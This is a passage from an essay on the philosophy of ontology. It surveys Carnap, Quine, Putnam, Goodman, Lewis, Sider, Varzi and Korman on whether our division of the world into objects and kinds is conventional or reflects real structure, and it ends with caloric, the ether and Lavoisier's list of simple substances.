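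Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known defence of the view that ontologies are only convenient. *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (Carnap, 1950) separates two kinds of question about existence. Internal questions arise within a "linguistic framework", a way of talking with rules for testing claims. For example, someone who already talks about physical things can check whether there is white paper on the desk by looking. External questions are about whether the whole system of things is real. Carnap argues that to call something real in the scientific sense is to give it a place in the system, so the word can't apply to the system itself. That leaves only a practical decision about whether to keep talking about things in this way.

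Facts can still influence the decision. Common observation strongly suggests using three coordinates for space, and Carnap says that if a ball really had left a sealed box at a séance, four might be advisable. How efficiently people get by with talk of things is also a matter of fact, but he insists that this efficiency only makes such talk advisable and doesn't confirm that things are real. Realists and idealists have argued for centuries without finding an observation that would settle the matter, which supports his view.

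Quine replied in 1951 that nobody can separate adopting rules for a language from adopting beliefs about the world, as Carnap's view requires. When physicists gave up Euclid's geometry for curved space-time, for example, they changed how they talked about distance and what they believed about it at the same time. If the two can't be separated, success counts in favour of a framework just as it does for a theory. Most philosophers consider this reply decisive, though Graham Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that it leaves the central points untouched.

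The earlier example of the two patches of pixels shows a strength of Carnap's view. He could accept that describing the patches as one object saves bits when they move together, and call that a good reason to use the one-object language. A realist who claims more than this has to explain what "they are one object" adds to "they always move together".

### Three individuals or seven

In 1987 Putnam described a world with three individuals, a, b and c, and asked how many objects it contains. One logician answers three. Another holds that any two or more objects together make up a further object, their sum, and so adds a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c to get seven. Putnam thought that both were right in their own languages. He used the example to argue against the view that the world is like dough, which our concepts cut up like cookie cutters. On that view the dough has parts before anyone cuts it,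 but the two logicians disagree about what those parts are.

The philosopher Eli Hirsch developed this into a view called quantifier variance. He holds that "there is" could mean different things in different languages, and that no one meaning is best for describing reality. A dispute is merely verbal if each side can translate every sentence of the other into one of its own that is true in the same circumstances. The first logician can read "there are seven things" as "there are seven ways to choose one or more individuals". The second can read "there are three things" as "there are three things without parts". Their dispute is then merely verbal, as when a British visitor says an office is on the first floor and an American visitor says the same office is on the second.

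But this matching fails if matter has no smallest parts, because the first logician then has no individuals to choose from and cannot translate what the second one says. Varzi (2014), in *Realism in the Desert*, also rejects the idea that "exists" has several meanings. On his view, someone who counts three objects is either mistaken or ignoring the sums, like a host who says "there is no beer" and means in the refrigerator. He admits that he might be the mistaken one, but he denies that both sides could be right. This leaves open how anyone could find out which side is right.

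Goodman went further than Putnam. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he argued that there are many right "versions", such as one in which the sun moves and one in which the Earth does. We can compare a version only with other versions, he said, never with the world itself. He concluded that we have no use for a single world behind them all, and that we make worlds by making right versions. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people did not make the stars. Goodman answered that we make a star as we make a constellation, by putting parts together and marking them off from everything else.

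The answer is plausible for Orion, whose stars lie at very different distances and have little physical connection. But gravity holds a star together, and did so before anyone grouped its parts. Goodman could reply that gravity belongs to a version too, but he accepted that some versions are wrong. An astronomer who treated Orion as a single body held together by gravity would soon make bad predictions, and that failure is hard to explain without mentioning something other than versions.

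### Rabbits and their complements

Quine asked whether two people who accept exactly the same sentences must be talking about the same objects. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage of a rabbit's life" also fit, because both are in view whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the word that seems to mean "same" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as".

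Quine later generalised the argument with what he called proxy functions:

1. Choose a rule f that pairs each object with a different one and never uses the same partner twice. For example, pair each object with the rest of the universe, assuming that this counts as an object.
2. Reinterpret every name. "Fido" now refers to everything except Fido.
3. Reinterpret every predicate to match. "Barks" now applies to whatever is left of the universe when something that barks is taken away.

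Every sentence, including "Fido barks", is then true in the same circumstances as before. An opponent's objection that Fido makes the noise and the rest of the universe doesn't also comes out true, because the same rule reinterprets "makes".

A learner that needs to predict has reason to posit whole rabbits rather than rabbit parts. In *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing*, Gładziejewski compares a brain that posits a rabbit with one that posits many arbitrary pieces of rabbit. The second brain has to track more causes and predicts no better. To predict that the pieces will move together, it also has to link them at a higher level, which amounts to positing a rabbit. Since infants group what moves together, the linguist has good reason to expect the speakers to do so too.

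This reply does not rule out proxy functions. An ontology of complements has one item for each rabbit, with the same relations among them, so it needs no extra causes. Its only disadvantage is that someone who starts from rabbits has to add the proxy function f to the definition of every word. Quine could reply that someone who started from complements would have to add a rule for getting back to rabbits.

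### The world's own structure

Lewis thought that facts about the world break such ties. In a 1983 paper, *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he argued that a few properties, probably including mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that things that share them really resemble each other. The longer it takes to define another property in terms of those few, the less natural it is, so green is more natural than grue. If two interpretations fit everything people say, the better one gives their words more natural meanings, so "barks" applies to dogs.

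As the paper's title suggests, Lewis's main argument was that this one distinction is useful for many problems in philosophy. That won't persuade anyone who thinks, like Carnap, that usefulness only makes a distinction advisable to adopt.

Theodore Sider extended the idea in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Its inhabitants ignore this plane and draw a slanting one, calling the fluid on one side of it "bred" and the fluid on the other "rue". Everything they say could be true, but Sider thinks they are still missing something, because a good description has to use the right terms as well as be true. He applies this to "there is" too. If one meaning of the phrase fits the world's structure best, Hirsch is wrong, and it is either true or false that Putnam's world contains seven objects.

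We can measure what the inhabitants lose by using "bred" instead of "red". Suppose a quarter of the bred fluid is blue and the rest is red. Someone who knows only that a sample is bred still has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its colour, while someone who knows that it is red has none. This makes "red" better for predicting colour, but "bred" would be better for predicting which side of the slanting plane a sample came from. Sider needs "red" to be better whatever anyone wants to predict.

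It is also unclear how anyone could discover which terms are right. Sider advises trusting the terms of our best theories, just as we trust those theories about what exists. Bas van Fraassen objected to Lewis's view that scientists might arrive at a simple and accurate theory whose terms were not the natural ones, and that nothing they observed would reveal this. Sider himself discusses an awkward example from logic, where we can define "and" using "or" and "not", or define "or" using "and" and "not". It is hard to believe that only one of these words matches the structure of the world.

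### Many correct classifications

Dupré accepts that kinds are real but denies that there is one right set of them, a position he calls "promiscuous realism". For example, botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping that doesn't matter to a cook. In Dupré's view, botanists and cooks both classify plants by real similarities, and neither has a better claim to have found the true kinds.

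Chemistry offers some support, even though the periodic table looks like the clearest case of a single correct classification. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, report that chemists have proposed hundreds of alternatives to it. One, for earth scientists, groups elements by how they behave in geology. Chemists also have to decide what counts as an element. Varzi points out that they treat deuterium, whose nucleus has an extra neutron, as a variety of hydrogen, but could have called it a separate element. In his view, the physical world has "too many discontinuities", so somebody has to pick among them.

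If every purpose brings its own kinds, though, even "animals that weigh between three and four kilograms" seems to count as a kind. The philosopher Richard Boyd's account excludes it, because he defined a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Interbreeding, common descent and a shared way of developing keep the features of tigers together. A tiger with three legs is still a tiger, and someone who knows a few of its features can predict many others. No such mechanism connects the features of animals that weigh three to four kilograms. Boyd concluded that a category supports prediction only if it fits the causes at work in the world.

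This allows many good classifications, but not every classification. It doesn't always settle how finely to divide things, because people have to judge when two mechanisms count as the same, as the philosopher Carl Craver objected. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, both raise blood sugar, but through different mechanisms. A doctor worried about eye damage may reasonably count them as one disease, while a doctor deciding whether to prescribe insulin has to count them as two.

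### Boundaries by decree

For objects, the matching dispute is whether any boundary exists without someone to draw it. Smith and Varzi (1997), in *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, imagine a perfectly uniform ball. Its surface would be a bona fide boundary because the material stops there, while its equator would be a fiat boundary because nothing in the ball changes there. Many objects have both kinds of boundary. The North Sea, for example, has shores, but people decided where it ends and the Atlantic begins.

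Smith and Varzi say that fiat boundaries also differ in that two of them can occupy exactly the same place. The northern edge of Maryland and the southern edge of Pennsylvania, for example, are two boundaries with no gap between them. The surfaces of two people kissing never coincide in this way, because at a small enough scale there are only particles that come close to each other.

But at that scale the ball loses its surface too. Smith and Varzi concede that, by the standards of physics, the surface of any solid body is a fiat boundary, like a smooth curve drawn through scattered data points. In his later essay, Varzi doubts that there are any bona fide boundaries. An apple is a swarm of particles, and its edge is no more definite than that of a swarm of bees. No fact determines whether the apple becomes part of him when he bites, swallows or digests it. Even a movement has no exact starting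 instant, because the particles of a body at rest are already moving and their motions average out to zero.

Varzi thinks people can still be wrong about artificial boundaries. The borders of Wyoming are artificial, but someone who thinks they are inside Wyoming when they are outside it is wrong. He also thinks that whether one thing is part of another doesn't depend on us.

Varzi's examples show that no boundary is perfectly sharp, but not that all boundaries depend on us equally. At the edge of a coin, the density drops from that of metal to that of air within a few atoms' width, while across the middle it doesn't drop at all. That difference would exist even if nobody had ever drawn a line. Varzi allows that some classifications support the laws of biology better than others, and says it is up to his critics to show that this takes more than convention. The patches of pixels are some evidence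 that it does, because changing only their motion changed how much a boundary saved.

### Which droplets make up the cloud

Gradual edges again raise the puzzle of the cloud that seems to be millions of clouds. Suppose it is unclear whether just 100 droplets belong to the cloud. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to include or exclude them, and each resulting collection seems to qualify as a cloud. Unger concluded that there are no clouds. Lewis suggested, among other things, that people count the candidates as one because they overlap almost completely.

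Smith and Varzi attribute the vagueness to our concepts. Many exact collections of molecules fit the name "Mount Everest" equally well, and nobody has chosen between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) uses the word "stone" to explain a common way to develop this idea. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each way of making "cloud" precise selects one of the 10³⁰ collections, so "there is exactly one cloud" is true, although no collection is definitely the cloud.

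That solution assumes that all the collections exist. According to universalism, they do, because any things whatever make up a further thing. There is then a "trout-turkey", made up of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main argument with a hammer. Someone brings the head and the handle together, a tiny distance at a time. If they make up nothing at first and a hammer at the end, there are two possibilities:

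- The hammer begins to exist at an exact point. But a fraction of a millimetre seems too small to explain why a new object exists.
- In some positions it is indeterminate whether there is a hammer. It is then also indeterminate whether there are two things or three, although "there are exactly three things" seems to contain no vague words.

If neither is acceptable, things either always make up something further or never do. The argument doesn't say which.

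Korman (2020), in *Conservatism, Counterexamples and Debunking*, accepts the second possibility. One of his examples is Pando, a stand of tens of thousands of genetically identical aspens in Utah with connected roots. He would consult the evidence about the roots and then his intuitions about whether such trees form one thing. If neither gave a clear answer, he would conclude that there isn't one. This view implies that the number of things in the world can be vague, which many philosophers find harder to believe than the existence of trout-turkeys.

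### The debunking argument

Korman believes in dogs and tree trunks but not in "trogs", objects made up of a dog and a tree trunk. Philosophers who reject this selective view often ask how we could have been so lucky. Sider wrote that it would be "nothing short of a miracle" if reality happened to match our conceptual scheme. John Hawthorne called it something of a biological or cultural accident that we draw the lines we do. Nobody had turned such remarks into a proper argument, so Korman did it for his opponents:

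1. Atoms arranged in the form of a tree, together with the survival value of seeing such arrangements as single objects, fully explain why people believe in trees. Whether the atoms really make up a further object plays no part.
2. Creatures built differently would have believed in different objects, whatever the facts were. If our beliefs are right, that is luck.
3. Nobody who learns this should go on believing in trees.

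The conclusion isn't that there are no trees, only that people have no good reason to believe in them.

Korman supports it with the case of Maria, who sees a picture of a red ball and believes that a red ball caused it. She then learns that the camera took the picture in black and white, that red and blue give the same shade of grey, and that a program chose red because the printer had more red ink. The ball may well be red, but Maria should stop believing that a red ball caused the picture. Critics replied that other printers would have given other colours, while all people see trees. In Korman's revised case, every copy of the program shows red because red ink was cheaper when someone wrote it, and Maria sees through implants that run the program, but she still has no good reason to trust the colour.

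Whether an ontology's usefulness counts for or against its truth depends on why it is useful. An ontology selected because it is useful can still be true, and the argument does not assume otherwise. Dennett's sailor finds a nautical chart useful because it is accurate, and Hoffman's theorem counts only against acting on a single best guess.

Gładziejewski argues that we divide the world into dogs and trees because of how the world is structured. A "trog", a single object made up of a dog and a tree trunk, is a poor hypothesis because the dog runs off and the trunk stays. Seen from one spot, a cat behind a fence might be several separate slices of cat, but a few steps to the side reveal the hidden parts. He also adapts a well-known argument for believing in successful scientific theories, claiming that it would be a miracle if a model kept predicting sensory input so well without at least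 roughly matching its causes.

This at least partly breaks the analogy with Maria. Her program had no data that distinguished red from blue, while our eyes receive plenty of information that distinguishes a dog from a trog. If dogs and trunks always moved together, people would probably see trogs. But the reply doesn't address whether atoms that move together also make up one further thing, because our senses would receive the same signals either way. Gładziejewski acknowledges that he leaves that version of the argument unanswered. He also allows that another ontology, one humans have never considered, might predict equally well.

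Korman himself replies that facts about which things make up objects do influence how people perceive and think. In his book *Objects* he calls this influence "apprehension" and thinks nothing else will block the argument. Such an influence is a lot to assume, since the atoms already seem to account for everything that reaches the eye.

Universalists have an easier reply. If dogs, trunks and trogs all exist, creatures that divided the world into different objects would also have been right, and evolution only affected which objects we notice. Fairchild and Hawthorne (2018), in *Against Conservatism in Metaphysics*, favour this kind of ontology. Korman disputes the reply in *Debunking Perceptual Beliefs about Ordinary Objects*. One difficulty is that universalism needs independent support. The argument from the hammer shows at most that things always make up something or never do, and the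 natural reason for rejecting "never" is that hammers obviously exist, which is the sort of belief in question.

### What outlived caloric and the ether

Scientists have often made good predictions with theories about things that don't exist, which counts against the argument that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes weren't real. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed many such cases, including Fresnel's ether and caloric, the weightless fluid that eighteenth-century chemists identified with heat.

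Caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be, helped explain the speed of sound. Newton's theory gave the speed in freezing air as about 280 metres a second, but the true figure is about 330. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the difference. A sound wave compresses the air too quickly for heat to escape, so the air warms up and pushes back harder. Laplace thought the compression released caloric hidden in the air. Physicists still use his correction, though they no longer believe caloric exists.

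Physicists gave up the claim that heat is a substance that cannot be created. Count Rumford reported in 1798 that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery, and in the 1840s James Joule found that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. The older measurements were still good. Equal amounts of water at 20 and 80 degrees still mix to give water at 50 degrees, and temperature and heat capacity are still quantities in physics. Physicists also gave up the ether but kept using Fresnel's equations.

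Structural realists take such cases as support for their view, but the history of chemistry suggests that kinds can survive a change of theory as well as structure. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier published a list of 33 simple substances that included caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Chemists still count 23 of them as elements, among them oxygen, sulphur and gold. Chemists could isolate oxygen, weigh it, combine it into a compound and recover it, but when Rumford tried to weigh heat, he found no weight.

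Lime was also on the list and could be weighed, but it lost its place because nineteenth-century chemists used electricity to extract a metal, calcium, from it. Which substances counted as simple had depended partly on how well chemists could break them down, just as the objects a learner finds by poking depend on how hard it pokes.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that all such sorting relies on hindsight. Lavoisier suspected that the earths, such as lime, were compounds, but he had no comparable doubts about caloric. A scientist today may be just as unable to tell which parts of a successful theory will last.

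Categories can also last for a bad reason. Dubova and Goldstone argue that scientific concepts influence the evidence later used to judge them. Researchers seldom look for differences between members of the same category, and they measure most accurately the features that separate one category from another. Psychologists still divide the mind into attention, memory and perception, much as they did over a century ago, and large collections of brain data have done little to change that. Long survival is therefore stronger support for a category when the evidence could have gone against it, as it did for lime.
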